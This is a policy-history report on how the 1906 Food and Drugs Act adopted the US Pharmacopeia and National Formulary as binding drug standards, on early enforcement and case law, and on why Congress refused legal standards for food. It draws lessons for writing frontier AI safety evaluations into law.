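# Private Standards in Public Law: The US Pharmacopeia, the 1906 Food and Drugs Act, and Safety Specifications for Frontier AI

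## The 1906 Act, the two drug books and the question for AI

On 30 June 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt signed the first broad federal law on food and medicines in the United States. Congress's *Pure food act* (1906), which historians usually call the Food and Drugs Act, banned interstate and foreign trade in adulterated or misbranded goods from the start of 1907. Congress adopted the tests in two existing books, the United States Pharmacopoeia (USP) and the National Formulary (NF), as the legal measure of a drug's strength, quality and purity instead of writing its own. Private bodies of physicians and pharmacists had produced both books for their own professions. Congress adopted no comparable book for food.

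Legislators now face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They could write safety tests into law themselves, have an agency write them, or give legal force to a private body's tests, as Congress did with drugs. The drug precedent is more than a century old, so its results can be studied. But it fits AI badly in one important respect, because drug books describe known substances, while a frontier model is new and its hazards are partly unknown.

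### The trade and the law

By the late nineteenth century many Americans lived in cities and ate food that they had not seen grown or made. The historian James Harvey Young describes in *The Long Struggle for the Law* how they lost the villager's ability to judge food at first hand, just as chemistry gave processors new ways to colour, flavour and preserve it. His example is a "strawberry jam" made of apple scraps, glucose, coal-tar dye and timothy seeds. Bazaco's (2020) review of Deborah Blum's book *The Poison Squad* lists formaldehyde in spoiled milk and arsenic in the yellow coating of children's candy. Patent medicines, the branded remedies of the day, could contain opium and alcohol, and their makers often kept the ingredients secret.

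Part of the pressure for a law came from the trade. Adulterated goods were cheaper and undercut honest producers, and state laws contradicted one another, so that one jam maker complained of having to manufacture differently for each state. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture, built a coalition of chemists, state officials, doctors, women's clubs and sympathetic firms. Whiskey blenders and patent-medicine makers blocked a law for years. Members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills since 1879 by the time Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, with its account of Chicago's meat-packing plants, created enough support to pass one.

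The Act created two offences, adulteration and misbranding. Adulteration was a defect in the product itself. A drug was adulterated if it fell short of the official book's standard or of the strength its seller claimed. A food was adulterated if, for example, the maker had substituted another substance, removed a valuable constituent, coloured it to hide damage, or added a poison that might injure health. Misbranding was a fault in the label or name. A product was misbranded if its label made a false or misleading statement, if it was sold under the name of another article, or if its label failed to declare any of eleven listed substances it contained, including alcohol, morphine, cocaine and heroin.

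The Act regulated labels and did not require approval before marketing, according to *Part I* of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) history of the law. Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the FDA, examined samples. If a sample appeared to break the law, the Secretary of Agriculture notified the person who had supplied it and offered a hearing. If there still appeared to be a violation, the Secretary sent the sworn analysis to a federal district attorney, who had a duty to prosecute. A first conviction for shipping goods that violated the Act across state lines carried a fine of up to $200. Later convictions could bring a fine of up to $300, up to a year's imprisonment, or both. The government could also sue the goods and ask a court to condemn them, and either side could demand a jury.

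The Bureau's chemists could start a case, but a judge or jury decided it. A court's job is much easier when it has a written test than when it must first work out what the product should have been.

Historians and lawyers often describe the Act as a "truth in labelling" law, which allows a product to be sold if its label truthfully states what it is. Young traces the idea to a popular assumption of the period, that the average buyer was prudent and would avoid risks once the label named them. The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed the idea in 1914, in a case about Antikamnia tablets, describing the Act's purpose as securing purity and informing "purchasers of what they are buying". The maker had correctly stated on the label that the tablets contained a drug called acetphenetidin and no acetanilid. But acetphenetidin is a derivative of acetanilid, which was on the list of eleven. The Court required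 the label to name acetanilid as the parent substance, because the derivative's name alone would mean nothing to most people.

Ten years later the Supreme Court went further in a case about 95 barrels of vinegar. The Douglas Packing Company had made the vinegar from dried apples and water and labelled it "apple cider vinegar made from selected apples". The government did not argue that it was harmful, or even inferior. The Court still found it misbranded, because cider is the pressed juice of apples and this vinegar was not made from that. A label that mentioned the dried apples would presumably have been acceptable. Congress had not defined "cider", so the justices relied on common usage and the agreed facts.

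A truthful label did not always protect a seller. In *United States v. Lexington Mill & Elevator Co.* (1914), the Supreme Court called preventing injury to public health the Act's primary purpose, and a seller could not escape liability for a harmful added poison by labelling the food a "compound". For medicines, the Court had held in 1911 that the Act did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress amended the Act the next year, but, as the FDA recounts, the government then had to prove that the maker intended to defraud, so a worthless remedy could still be legal if it was pure and of full strength.

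### The two books

The USP began as a project of physicians. *United States Pharmacopeial Convention*, the organisation's own history by Tirumalai and Long, dates it to 1817, when Lyman Spalding proposed a national book of medicines to the New York County Medical Society. On 1 January 1820 eleven physicians met as delegates in the old Senate chamber of the Capitol, calling themselves the United States Pharmacopoeial Convention, and they published the first USP that year. They met in a government building but expected no government enforcement. According to the preface reprinted in *The Pharmacopœia of the United States of America, 1820*, an 1821 review for English readers, druggists and doctors worked from whichever book was convenient, so a patient could receive an essentially different medicine from the one prescribed. The USP gave apothecaries a single recipe for each name so that they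 could make what the prescriber intended. Reception was mixed, and one American critic wanted the convention's members to buy back the whole printing before a copy reached Europe. The Convention came to revise the book every ten years, and pharmacists became a regular part of the work from the 1850 revision.

In 1885 the American Pharmaceutical Association appointed a committee with one member from each state association, and in 1888 it published the *National Formulary of Unofficial Preparations* (NF). The "unofficial" preparations were the elixirs, emulsions, syrups and other mixtures that the USP had left out. Pharmacists had been making these from varying recipes, so a customer might notice a different colour or taste and suspect a mistake. A notice reprinted under the heading *Miscellany* in a medical periodical of September 1888 welcomed the NF's aim but objected to a second standard,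 on the ground that two standards are "equivalent to no standard". Rhode, in *A Synopsis of New Remedies, Rare Chemicals and Preparations* (1890), claimed that all advanced pharmacists owned the NF and followed it implicitly. Rhode was a Chicago manufacturer advertising preparations made to authoritative formulas, so the claim is weak evidence of what pharmacists did, but better evidence that a manufacturer could already use the NF to sell products.

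When Congress gave the USP and the NF legal force in 1906, the USP contained many tests, while the NF was still mostly formulas. The early USP held recipes and nothing on the purity of chemicals. In the 1880 revision, the pharmacist Charles Rice, who chaired the Committee of Revision, replaced outdated recipes with chemical formulas and precise tests for purity. The edition in force in 1906 gave permitted percentages of impurities and assays for several drugs. According to Tirumalai and Long, the NF introduced standards of identity, strength, quality and purity only in its fourth edition, in 1916.

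### What a standard is, and what recognition does

A technical standard, as the term is used here, is a way of checking a product, whereas a recipe is a way of making one. A standard has three parts: a property, a test for that property, and an acceptance limit, which is the result that a product must reach or stay below. The FDA's *Q6A Specifications* (2000), non-binding guidance on new drugs from an international harmonisation project, defines a specification in nearly the same way, as a list of tests, references to analytical procedures, and acceptance criteria. For opium, the property might be its morphine content, the test a particular chemical assay, and the limit a minimum percentage. Each part is a separate decision. Two assays of different sensitivity can pass different batches under the same limit, and a strict limit does not protect anyone if the property is unimportant.

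Recognition is the legal act that gives a private standard some effect in law. Without it, use of the standard is voluntary, as with the first USP, which had only the authority that medical societies and their members chose to give it. A weaker form of recognition treats the standard as evidence. Following it helps a firm show that it met its legal duty, and a firm that departs from it may have to explain why, but the duty itself comes from another source. The food standards that the Bureau of Chemistry drew up informally with outside experts from 1903 had at most this status, and the FDA notes that courts disagreed on how they could be used in a case.

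The strongest form is binding effect, where failing the standard is itself a breach. Congress tried this on a small scale in 1848, when it required imported drugs to meet the USP's standards of strength and purity. The 1906 Act extended it to domestic trade but exempted sellers who declared a different standard on the container. Federal agencies now do something similar when they "incorporate by reference", adopting an outside document into a rule by naming it instead of reprinting it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, which compiles their rules, agencies must tell users that the incorporated publication is a requirement.

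A law can incorporate a private standard statically, by adopting one dated edition, or dynamically, by also adopting whatever revisions the private body makes later. The international standards organisations IEC and ISO call these dated and undated references. Agencies today must use the static form, because under the Code's *§ 1.51.1 Policy* approval covers a single edition and excludes future amendments. Congress chose the dynamic form in 1906 by pointing to the test official "at the time of investigation". With a static reference, public officials see every word before it binds anyone, but the text ages until they act again. A dynamic reference stays current, but it lets a private committee change what is illegal without a vote by the legislature. That may have seemed a small concession when the committee revised its book once a decade, but it would be a large one in a field that changes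 every few months.

### The question for AI

In AI, an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. To find out whether a model could break into company networks, for example, an evaluator might build a simulated network of fifty machines, give the model ordinary hacking tools and ten attempts, and count the machines it takes over without human help. The property is the ability to attack networks, and the test is the simulation, including the tools and the number of attempts. If a law required developers to add safeguards to any model that took over more than five machines, the acceptance limit would be five.

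All of these numbers are invented, and someone would have to choose the real ones. The choice matters because a model that stays under the limit with ten attempts may well exceed it with a hundred. Public and private bodies already write evaluations like this, mostly for voluntary use. Who should specify the property, the test and the limit that a law enforces? Legal recognition of a private body's specifications might give courts and regulators something definite to enforce, as the USP did for drugs. It might also let the body's members, or the firms that pay for its work, decide how strict the law is.

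The drug books had an easier subject than frontier AI. The physicians of 1820 set out to select substances whose utility was "most fully established and best understood", and they put 71 others, of secondary or doubtful efficacy, on a separate list. Modern drug regulation also puts understanding first. In the FDA's guidance, a specification confirms the quality of a product that the manufacturer has already characterised thoroughly during development. Evaluators of a new frontier model are often trying to characterise the model and confirm its quality at the same time. They can test only for hazards they have thought of, and a good result on the simulated network is no evidence about a hazard for which nobody has written a test.

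Drugs and frontier models also differ in how they are supplied. Tirumalai and Long report that the 1890 revision left out patented and trademarked drugs. They quote Remington, a leader of the USP's revision work, explaining that a standard needs "more than one source of supply or manufacture" to be operative. A drug monograph (the entry for one substance) covers something that many firms make. Every proprietary frontier model has a single maker, so an AI standard would probably have to cover a hazard or a capability across many models.

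Drug standards do offer some precedent for working with limited knowledge. The convention hoped that its list of doubtful substances would prompt further investigation of them. In its guidance, the FDA accepts that manufacturers may have little data when they first apply for approval, and recommends reviewing and adjusting the initial limits as experience with the product accumulates. This approach depends on the product staying on the market unchanged for long enough to learn about it, which frontier models seldom do.

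## How the Act turned a private drug book into law

The drug provisions of the 1906 Act fill about a page. They regulate the use of drug names and don't specify the strength of any medicine. A seller who used a name found in the USP or the NF had to supply what the book described or state the difference on the container.

### The wording of the drug clause

Section 6 of the Act defines "drug" as every medicine and preparation recognised in either book, and any substance or mixture intended for "the cure, mitigation, or prevention of disease" in people or animals. An entry in either book was therefore enough to make an article a drug. Intended use alone was also enough, which brought in the patent medicines that neither book mentioned. In *The Food and Drugs Act, June 30, 1906*, a lawyer's guide for manufacturers and dealers, Greeley (1907) took the definition to include hair tonics, medicinal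 soap and tooth powder. Castor oil was a drug when sold as a medicine, but not when sold for dressing leather.

Section 7 defines adulteration. Its main rule for drugs, which this report calls the official-standard rule, applies to any drug sold "under or by a name recognized" in the USP or the NF. Such a drug is adulterated if its strength, quality or purity differs from the book's standard when measured by "the test laid down" in the edition official at the time.

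This rule applied only to drugs sold under a name that had an official standard. A government chemist could not use it to call a drug sold under an invented name adulterated, however weak the drug was.

The word "differs" covered drugs that were too strong as well as those that were too weak, and with a poisonous plant such as belladonna the strong batch might be the more dangerous. The rule also relied on the book for both the test and the required result, so a seller could not defend a drug with a different assay that gave a better figure.

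The Act judged a drug by the edition of the USP in force when the drug was investigated, not when it was made or sold. Read literally, this rule meant that stock made correctly under one edition could become legally adulterated when the next took effect. Greeley warned readers in 1907 that a revision of the USP was under way or about to begin. The Act gave no federal official the power to change a standard that seemed wrong. Congress partly filled this gap in 1938.

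The official-standard rule had an exception, the variation clause. A drug defined in either book was not adulterated "under this provision" if the seller plainly stated the drug's own standard of strength, quality or purity on the container. A bare warning that the drug was not of USP quality would probably not have qualified, because the clause required the seller to state the actual standard.

Any drug, whether or not the books listed it, was also adulterated if its strength or purity fell below the professed standard, meaning the one its seller claimed for it. This rule still bound a seller who used the variation clause, so the government could enforce the seller's own standard in place of the official one. Section 8, on misbranding, also required the label to be truthful and to declare any of the eleven listed substances the drug contained.

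### One weak drug under three labels

Suppose the USP requires a certain powdered root to contain 10% active ingredient, and that this ingredient is not one of the eleven listed substances. A manufacturer makes a batch containing 7%, or 70% of the official strength, and ships it to another state. The root and figures are invented, but the rules are the Act's.

| What the label states | Result | Reason |
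|---|---|---|
| The USP name and nothing about strength | Unlawful | The powder differs from the official standard, and the container states no other |
| The USP name, with "contains 7%, or 70% of official strength" | Lawful | The variation clause applies, and the powder meets its stated strength |
| "Harper's Restorative", a name in neither book, with no strength claimed | Lawful as to strength | No official standard belongs to the name, and the seller has professed none |

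With only the USP name on the label, the offence is adulteration. The official-standard rule mentions neither intent nor harm, so the government could rely on the label, the laboratory result and proof of shipment. If the maker had also printed "U.S.P." on the label, the powder would have fallen below its professed standard too, and the label would have been false.

The same powder is legal if its label states its strength. Greeley gave almost the same example, a mixture made to a recognised formula at half strength, and thought that the words "½ Strength" on the bottle would be enough. But if the label states 70% of official strength and the powder has only 60%, it is adulterated under the professed-standard rule.

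Harper's Restorative does not count as adulterated, because its label states no strength that a chemist could check. If the label claimed 10% of the active ingredient, the batch would be adulterated, just as it would be if sold under the plain USP name. A secret remedy's maker who left its strength off the label therefore faced a lighter rule than a manufacturer selling a standard medicine under its standard name.

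The variation clause also depended on someone reading the label. A druggist buying a stock bottle could read it, but a patient given a powder made from that bottle usually had to rely on the druggist. Greeley noted that this part of the Act did not apply to prescriptions compounded and sold within one state. A contributor to *The American Journal of Pharmacy, March, 1907* told colleges of pharmacy that the pharmacist would now be responsible for the identity and quality of what he sold. That was an overstatement under the federal Act alone, although state law could make it true.

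### From sample to court

To enforce the rule, the government had to connect a laboratory result with a particular seller and shipment. Three cabinet secretaries issued regulations in October 1906 that set out the procedure. An authorised agent bought the article on the open market, noted its markings and the seller's name, and divided the sample into three sealed parts. One part went to the seller or the firm that guaranteed the goods, one to a government chemist, and one to the Secretary of Agriculture to hold in reserve. The firm could have its own chemist test the same material, and Greeley advised firms to do so at once. A dealer who held a signed guaranty from the supplier was safe from prosecution, and the supplier became liable instead.

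If the government's chemist found a violation, the Act required a hearing, which was private and dealt only with questions of fact. The firm could question the analysis and offer evidence of a mistake, and the Secretary could order a fresh examination. Greeley thought the hearing was the best time to stop a case, because once a prosecution began, the public would hear of it whatever the verdict.

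Hayes and Ruff (1933), in *The Administration of the Federal Food and Drugs Act*, described a longer route to prosecution. By then a recommendation went from the local inspection station to a district chief and on to Washington, where a specialist laboratory and a departmental solicitor usually examined it before the Department of Justice received the papers. At least six officials reviewed each case. Harvey Wiley, who had left the Bureau of Chemistry in 1912, complained of too much red tape.

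At trial the government also had to prove that the goods had crossed a state line or come from abroad. Fisher (1933) pointed out in *The Proposed Food and Drugs Act* that the 1906 Act barred adulterated goods from interstate and foreign commerce but did not directly punish adulteration. Outside the District of Columbia and the territories, there was therefore no offence until a shipment took place.

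Seizure was quicker. According to Hayes and Ruff, officials held no hearing in seizure cases, where delay might allow the goods to disappear into the market. Greeley doubted in 1907 that the government could seize goods in transit without further legislation, since the Act seemed to require an analysis and a hearing first. A federal court rejected that reading two years later in *United States v. Sixty-Five Casks Liquid Extracts* (1909), which concerned goods belonging to the Knowlton Danderine Company. It held that the government could seize goods without a preliminary examination by the Department of Agriculture or notice to the firm.

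A drug's label could still defeat a government seizure. In 1910 the government seized five boxes of asafoetida, a gum resin then used as a medicine, from the drug firm Smith, Kline & French, alleging that it was adulterated. The firm asked for its goods back, and District Judge Holland ruled against the government in *United States v. Five Boxes of Asafœtida* (1910). Fisher read the decision as holding that goods were immune if the firm receiving them had labelled them properly before the seizure. On the same day, Holland dismissed a companion case, *United States v. Nine Boxes of Asafœtida* (1910), for the same reasons and ordered the government to return those boxes too. The outcome fits the variation clause, under which an accurate label could make a substandard drug legal.

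Swann (2005), in *The Formation and Early Work of the Drug Laboratory*, reports that from 1909 to 1910 the Bureau's inspection laboratory examined more than 900 drug samples from interstate trade and more than 1,200 from imports. It recommended prosecution for 115, and comparatively few of those went to court. Swann, a historian at the FDA, blames the slow progress on several things, including weaknesses in the Act, a shortage of staff, Wiley's preference for food cases and the state of the tests.

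Those tests were not equally reliable. Lyman Kebler, who ran the Bureau's drug laboratory, had organised comparisons in which several chemists analysed similar samples by different methods. For morphine in opium, the latest USP assay gave the most consistent results of any method they tried. For aconite, a poisonous plant, results from the USP's recommended method varied by 51% from the average, while those from another established method varied by only 10%. A firm accused of selling weak aconite could reasonably have questioned whether the official test had measured the drug's strength correctly.

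Many articles had no assay at all. A. R. Todd, a drug official in Michigan, counted them in 1913 and reported in his paper *The United States Pharmacopeia and National Formulary* that about 1% of the USP's 961 articles had an assay for every ingredient, and only 29% had both an official definition and a reliable assay. The other 71% could still have simpler tests of identity or purity. But for most of the book, an inspector could not have used the official method to prove a case like that of the powdered root, where strength was at issue.

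Todd's example was an elixir of iron, quinine and strychnine. The official text gave no percentage of iron, so a chemist had to work it out by tracing the elixir back to a tincture, the tincture to a solution and the solution to a quantity of metallic iron. Todd imagined explaining this to a jury until the defence lawyer asked for dismissal because there was no official standard. For Seidlitz powders, a laxative sold in pairs of papers, the USP gave an exact weight for each paper but no tolerance, so nobody could tell whether a blue paper weighing 9.5 grams instead of 10.33 was an offence or an ordinary variation.

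In these cases the law had adopted a property without a usable test for it, or a target without a limit on how far a drug could deviate from it. Todd observed that neither book was originally meant to be a standard in the way officials now used it. Druggists could work around such gaps when the books were only guides, but a prosecutor could not. An AI evaluation written for researchers might cause similar difficulty in court if it described a procedure but did not say how much the results could vary.

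The USP needed the government's help to fill some gaps. Chemical assays were useless for certain drugs, including ergot, so pharmacologists tested these drugs on animals against a reference sample. The USP asked the Bureau to supply manufacturers with such samples. Wiley supported the idea, but the Secretary of Agriculture refused in 1910 because he thought it fell outside the Bureau's legal functions. The Bureau did not agree to supply the samples until the early 1920s.

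For more common drugs, the official standards at least made it possible to detect products that fell short. Swann cites a count of about 9,000 samples of six USP drugs collected in 1911, of which roughly 45% did not comply. This suggests that four years of enforcement had not come close to making compliance the norm in the market. The count can't be used to tell whether the Act had improved drug quality, because it covers only six drugs and there is no matching count from before 1906.

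### Why Congress relied on the two books

The USP was already in use as a legal standard before 1906. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Evolution of the Pharmacopoeia* (2018) dates the book's official status to 1848, which is correct for imports. That year's import law required special customs examiners to check foreign drugs against the USP or one of several foreign pharmacopoeias. Greeley understood its provisions to still be in force in 1907, so Congress was extending a federal practice that had lasted almost sixty years.

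The states had gone further. New York's 1881 adulteration law covered drugs sold within the state and treated a drug sold under a USP name as adulterated if it differed from the USP's standard of strength, quality or purity. It also had a rule on the standards sellers claimed for their drugs. The 1906 Act's wording is very close to that of the New York law. Federal bills had also begun to cover drug adulteration in 1881, and by the time one passed, several state legislatures had used the USP in their own laws.

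Members of Congress argued at length about standards for food but said almost nothing about the drug clause or the two books it recognized, the Pharmacopeia and the National Formulary. They may have thought the matter settled, or few of them may have considered what it meant to give a private committee's text the force of law. The arrangement was unusual internationally. A 1926 survey of 23 countries' pharmacopoeias in *The Chemist and Druggist* found only two that had begun as private projects, those of the United States and Venezuela.

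The reasons historians usually give are inferences from the circumstances. The most convincing is that the government could not have written its own drug standards in time. Kebler took up his post only in March 1903. According to Swann, he and his collaborators worked only on opium for their first two or three years together, then moved on to cinchona, ipecac and nux vomica in 1905 and to aconite, belladonna and coca in 1906. By the year the Act passed, they had compared assays for seven crude drugs, while the USP had 961 articles. As late as 1911, the federal government employed fewer than 300 chemists.

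The USP was easier to adopt because doctors already prescribed by its names and druggists bought and sold by them. Some manufacturers were also already testing their products. Swann notes that Parke-Davis hired a chemist to standardise its drugs in 1880 and was selling twenty chemically assayed extracts within three years. If the government had set a different standard, the same drug name would have meant one thing in the pharmacy and another in court.

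It is harder to explain why the Act adopted the NF, which was still mainly a book of recipes in 1906. A historian of pharmacy credits James Beal, a pharmacist who chaired the USP's board of trustees, with the adoption of both books. If that is right, a leader of one of the private bodies helped to arrange the legal status of its book. However, the account dates from a century after the event and does not separately explain the choice of the NF.

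Two circumstances make Congress's decision to add the second book less surprising, though neither proves why it did so. A law based only on the USP would have had no official standard for the NF's mixtures, many of which druggists sold every day. The NF's publisher, the American Pharmaceutical Association, also had close ties with the Bureau. Wiley announced the new drug laboratory at the association's 1902 meeting, and the association's committee on adulteration worked with Kebler on assays.

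The same historian credits Beal with suggesting the variation clause to soften manufacturers' resistance to the USP standards. The clause made the two books much easier to accept. A manufacturer could keep selling a product that differed from the strength set by a committee of doctors and pharmacists, as long as it printed the real strength on the container. Swann calls the clause a loophole, since it let manufacturers sell substandard drugs. But it also allowed legitimate dilutions and limited the damage a mistaken monograph could do. A firm that thought the committee had set the wrong figure could state another and keep selling without waiting for the next revision.

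Congress therefore gave the private bodies less power than a summary of the Act suggests, because they could define what a medicine's official name meant but had no control over what anyone was allowed to sell.

### Secret remedies and claims of cure

The books did little about patent medicines. A remedy with its own brand name had no monograph, so the government could use only the professed-standard rule and the provisions on misbranding. Government chemists could still check, without a monograph, whether a remedy's label declared any of the eleven listed substances it contained. From 1907 to 1910, one of the Bureau's laboratories tested about half of an estimated 800 brands of headache, cold and influenza remedies. Many were mixtures, and the chemists had to develop ways to measure each drug because the books had no tests for the combinations.

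Critics thought this was not enough. In 1910 George McCabe, the Department of Agriculture's solicitor, accused Wiley and Kebler of neglecting patent medicines and named 41 he had recently bought, all with probably fraudulent labels. Wiley showed that the Bureau was investigating or had already recommended prosecution for all but ten of them.

False claims of cure were a more serious problem. The standards in the USP and the NF covered a medicine's contents, so a medicine could meet every one of them and still be useless for the disease named on its label. Officials at first treated a false claim of cure as ordinary misbranding, since section 8 prohibited any label statement that was "false or misleading in any particular". They had some success, as in the case Swann describes of Radol, a liquid supposedly treated with radium to cure cancer. The Bureau's analysts found that it was neither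 radioactive nor effective. The Post Office issued a fraud order that closed the business, and the government won a criminal case under the 1906 Act. The missing radioactivity was a matter of composition, which a laboratory could check just as it could check the morphine in opium.

In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court held that the Act's ban on misbranding did not cover false claims about a drug's medical effects. The defendant had shipped tablets labelled as a treatment for cancer, and the government alleged that he knew they were worthless. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, read the Act as covering only false statements about an article's identity, possibly including its strength, quality and purity. He doubted that Congress meant to set legal criteria where medical opinions were far apart. He also pointed out that the Act sent questions of misbranding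 to the Bureau of Chemistry, a natural choice to judge what a product contained but an odd one to judge whether it cured cancer.

Justice Charles Evans Hughes dissented, joined by two colleagues. Hughes accepted that doctors often disagree honestly about treatments. But he thought that a seller who called a product a cure when he knew it was worthless was stating a falsehood, not an opinion, and that the plain words of section 8 covered it. His reading fits the phrase "in any particular" better, while Holmes's fits the Act's means of enforcement, which included chemists and two drug books to determine what a medicine contained but nothing comparable for whether it worked.

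Congress responded in August 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, named after Representative Swagar Sherley of Kentucky. It added to the definition of misbranding any statement about a drug's curative or therapeutic effect that was "false and fraudulent". The word "fraudulent" meant that the government had to prove an intention to deceive, whereas for other label statements it had only to show that they were false or misleading. Suppose that the maker of Harper's Restorative had printed "cures consumption" on every bottle. The Act did not cover this claim after *Johnson*. The amendment made it an offence, but only if the government could prove both that the powder did not cure consumption and that the maker meant to deceive, so a maker who sincerely believed in the powder still did not violate the Act.

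The amendment's first major test began in December 1912, when the government seized cases of Eckman's Alterative, whose packages contained circulars claiming that it cured tuberculosis. Hughes (1916), now writing for the Court in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States*, upheld the amendment. He held that Congress had deliberately left honest differences of medical opinion alone, and that the government's pleadings were sufficient because they alleged that the claim was both false and intended to deceive. The decision also confirmed that Congress could regulate circulars inside a package. The Act still did not cover newspaper advertisements, and a bill to control them was before Congress when Fisher wrote in 1933.

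Cases about claims to cure also needed different evidence. To show that a standard drug was too weak, the government could call a chemist who had followed the official test, if the book contained a good one. Hayes and Ruff report that in cases about therapeutic claims, the government usually added testimony from respected local physicians, and in important cases it might call nationally known doctors and scientists. Congress had no book to borrow that set out what each remedy could cure, so the two sides had to argue the question again before each jury.

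## Why Congress refused legal standards for food

By 1906 government chemists had been drafting food standards for nearly a decade, and the Secretary of Agriculture had proclaimed several sets. One version of the pure food bill would have required him to keep setting standards to guide officials and courts. The Act that Roosevelt signed left out this requirement, and federal officials spent the next three decades trying to prove in court what foods such as jam should contain.

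### The chemists' standards

The first American food standards were state laws that protected local products, such as Vermont maple syrup, from imitations. Junod (2000), in *Food Standards and the Peanut Butter & Jelly Sandwich*, a history published by the FDA, dates the first national committee on food standards to 1897, when the Association of Official Agricultural Chemists set one up under Harvey Wiley. The association worked to make methods of food analysis uniform. Its chemists could measure the fat in a sample of milk, but could not tell whether someone had skimmed it without knowing how much fat ordinary milk contained.

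In June 1902 Congress authorised the Secretary of Agriculture to set purity standards for food, with the committee's advice, and funded the work. Secretary James Wilson proclaimed the first set in November 1903. USDA's circular *Standards of Purity for Food Products* (1903) covered meat, dairy products, sugars and spices, among other foods. Schedules for grain products, fruit and vegetables were still being prepared.

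Standard milk had to contain at least 12% total solids, at least 8.5% solids other than fat, and at least 3.25% fat. Milk that barely met the last two limits would have had 11.75% total solids and failed the first. The circular also required milk to come from healthy, properly fed cows, and excluded milk from fifteen days before calving to five days after. A laboratory could check the percentages but probably couldn't determine how the farmer had fed the cow.

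The committee set its limits inside the extremes that chemists had recorded, because it thought the extremes usually came from abnormal production. Falling outside the limits was therefore evidence that a food was of poor or abnormal quality, but not proof of fraud. The committee normally kept the trade's meaning for a name if that meaning was already settled. It sent each draft to the firms concerned for criticism and met them if they asked. It left preservatives and colourings, the most disputed subject, for a later schedule.

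Wiley and four other men signed the 1903 food standards. *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law* (Wiley, 1929) identifies the other four as officers of agricultural colleges and experiment stations in Pennsylvania, Connecticut, Kentucky and Ohio, so the committee consisted largely of public chemists. Congress had named their association in the 1902 law, and a cabinet secretary had to approve what they wrote. The food standards had a stronger claim to be public than the USP did, so Congress can't have rejected them simply because it preferred government standards to private ones.

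### The tea case

Before 1906, tea was the only food with a national legal standard. Under an 1897 act, the Secretary of the Treasury set minimum standards for imported tea on the advice of a board of seven experts. The standards were physical samples of tea kept at the main custom houses. Examiners compared each import with these samples using the trade's usual methods, including brewing.

In January 1902 a New York firm imported eight packages of green tea. The examiner rejected them because they fell below the standard in "cup quality" (taste and flavour). According to the government's own evidence, the tea was pure but low in quality. The importer did not export it within the six months allowed. The government had the tea destroyed, and the importer sued the collector of the port.

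The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904). It held that Congress had made the policy decision, to keep out the lowest grades of tea, and had left officials only to carry it out. It also held that nobody had a right to import goods that Congress wanted to exclude. Because the Court relied on Congress's very broad power over foreign trade, the decision did not settle whether an official could set similar standards for food made and sold within the United States.

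The decision still alarmed some food manufacturers, because officials could now lawfully keep a pure food off the market if experts thought it tasted poor. According to Junod, the ruling confirmed the worst fears of whiskey blenders and of firms making inferior foods, many of them chemically preserved. They expected the government to use any legal standard to declare their products illegal. DeWitt reports in *A Brief History of Tea* that Congress did not repeal the tea law until 1996, when the programme cost less than $200,000 a year.

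### How the provision disappeared

On 21 June 1906 Representative James Mann of Illinois explained the House committee's bill. Section 9, as the Congressional Record (1906) summarises it, required the Secretary of Agriculture to set food standards to guide officials and inform the courts. He could consult the chemists' committee and a similar committee of state dairy and food officials. He would also decide whether preservatives were wholesome, and any interested party could require him to appoint five disinterested experts to investigate. The Senate's bill had no such section.

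Mann's main argument was for uniformity. If state officials helped write the standards, he said, their states would be more likely to adopt them, and a manufacturer would face the same rules in New York and Texas. He asked for only limited legal force. Standards for "guidance" and "information" would probably have been strong evidence of what a food should contain, whereas the drug clause made a departure from the USP an offence in itself unless the label disclosed it.

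The House passed its bill two days later by 241 votes to 17, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 59th Congress*. Members of both chambers then agreed in conference on a final text that had no provision for food standards and no money for the committee's work. Junod attributes both omissions to senators sympathetic to the blenders and the makers of preserved foods.

Wiley wrote to William Frear, the committee's chairman, that he could think of nothing "more vicious" in the modern history of American legislation. His letter is dated 25 May, four weeks before Mann's speech, so it must refer to an earlier defeat, perhaps the loss of the appropriation. In his 1929 book, Wiley instead blamed the department's solicitor, who he said had persuaded the Secretary to end the committee by having its authority dropped from the appropriation bill. Wiley gave no date for this, but the solicitor for much of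 his time at the department was George McCabe, with whom he had feuded for years. Senators and the solicitor may both have played a part.

The chemists, who had issued a further set of standards in March 1906, kept working after the Act became law. On 19 November, almost five months later, they were still circulating a tentative draft for comment.

### Four explanations

Industry opposition is the usual explanation, and the best evidence for it concerns whiskey. Mann told the House that distillers of straight whiskey and firms that made whiskey from neutral alcohol, colouring and flavouring had each asked for an amendment that would have put the other out of business. His committee refused both, but a power to fix standards would have let the Secretary settle the dispute later, with advice from Wiley, whose views were well known. According to The Oxford Companion to Spirits and Cocktails,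 Wiley wanted to restrict the name "whisky" to spirits and water aged in oak and to make sellers call everything else "imitation whisky".

Other firms were lobbying too. The New York Times' report of Mann's speech, *Short-weight Packages and Doctored Cherries Shown*, describes several suspiciously similar amendments that Mann had traced to a New York importer of eggs preserved in boric acid. The importer wanted to remove the section on imports, so this is evidence of how a firm could get its wording before Congress, but not of who removed the standards.

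Many food manufacturers had no objection to standards. Greeley, whose clients were manufacturers and dealers, wrote in 1907 that firms aiming to sell pure food generally accepted the published standards as correct, with a few exceptions. One was the standard for ice cream, because many makers thought its 14% butterfat minimum was too high. Opposition was strongest among firms whose products a strict definition would have excluded.

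A second explanation is that food had no equivalent of the USP. Congress had only a few recent circulars, which did not yet cover everything. Some products, such as saccharin and baking powder, were so new that there was little tradition to consult. This helps explain why the House committee proposed giving an official a continuing power to fix standards, but not why Congress removed that power and put nothing in its place, when it could have adopted the finished standards for milk, butter and spices.

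Experts disagreed about the safety of preservatives. Some thought small amounts of boric or benzoic acid harmless, while others thought any amount a burden on the body. Mann said his committee did not believe enough was known to decide. Wiley later reported a survey of several hundred physiologists and dietitians, who judged chemical preservatives injurious by 218 to 33. They also rejected, by 183 to 68, the idea that regulations could set a permitted amount of an injurious substance. Wiley called the results overwhelming, although one of his questions offered a choice between two alternatives and he reported the answers as "affirmative" and "negative".

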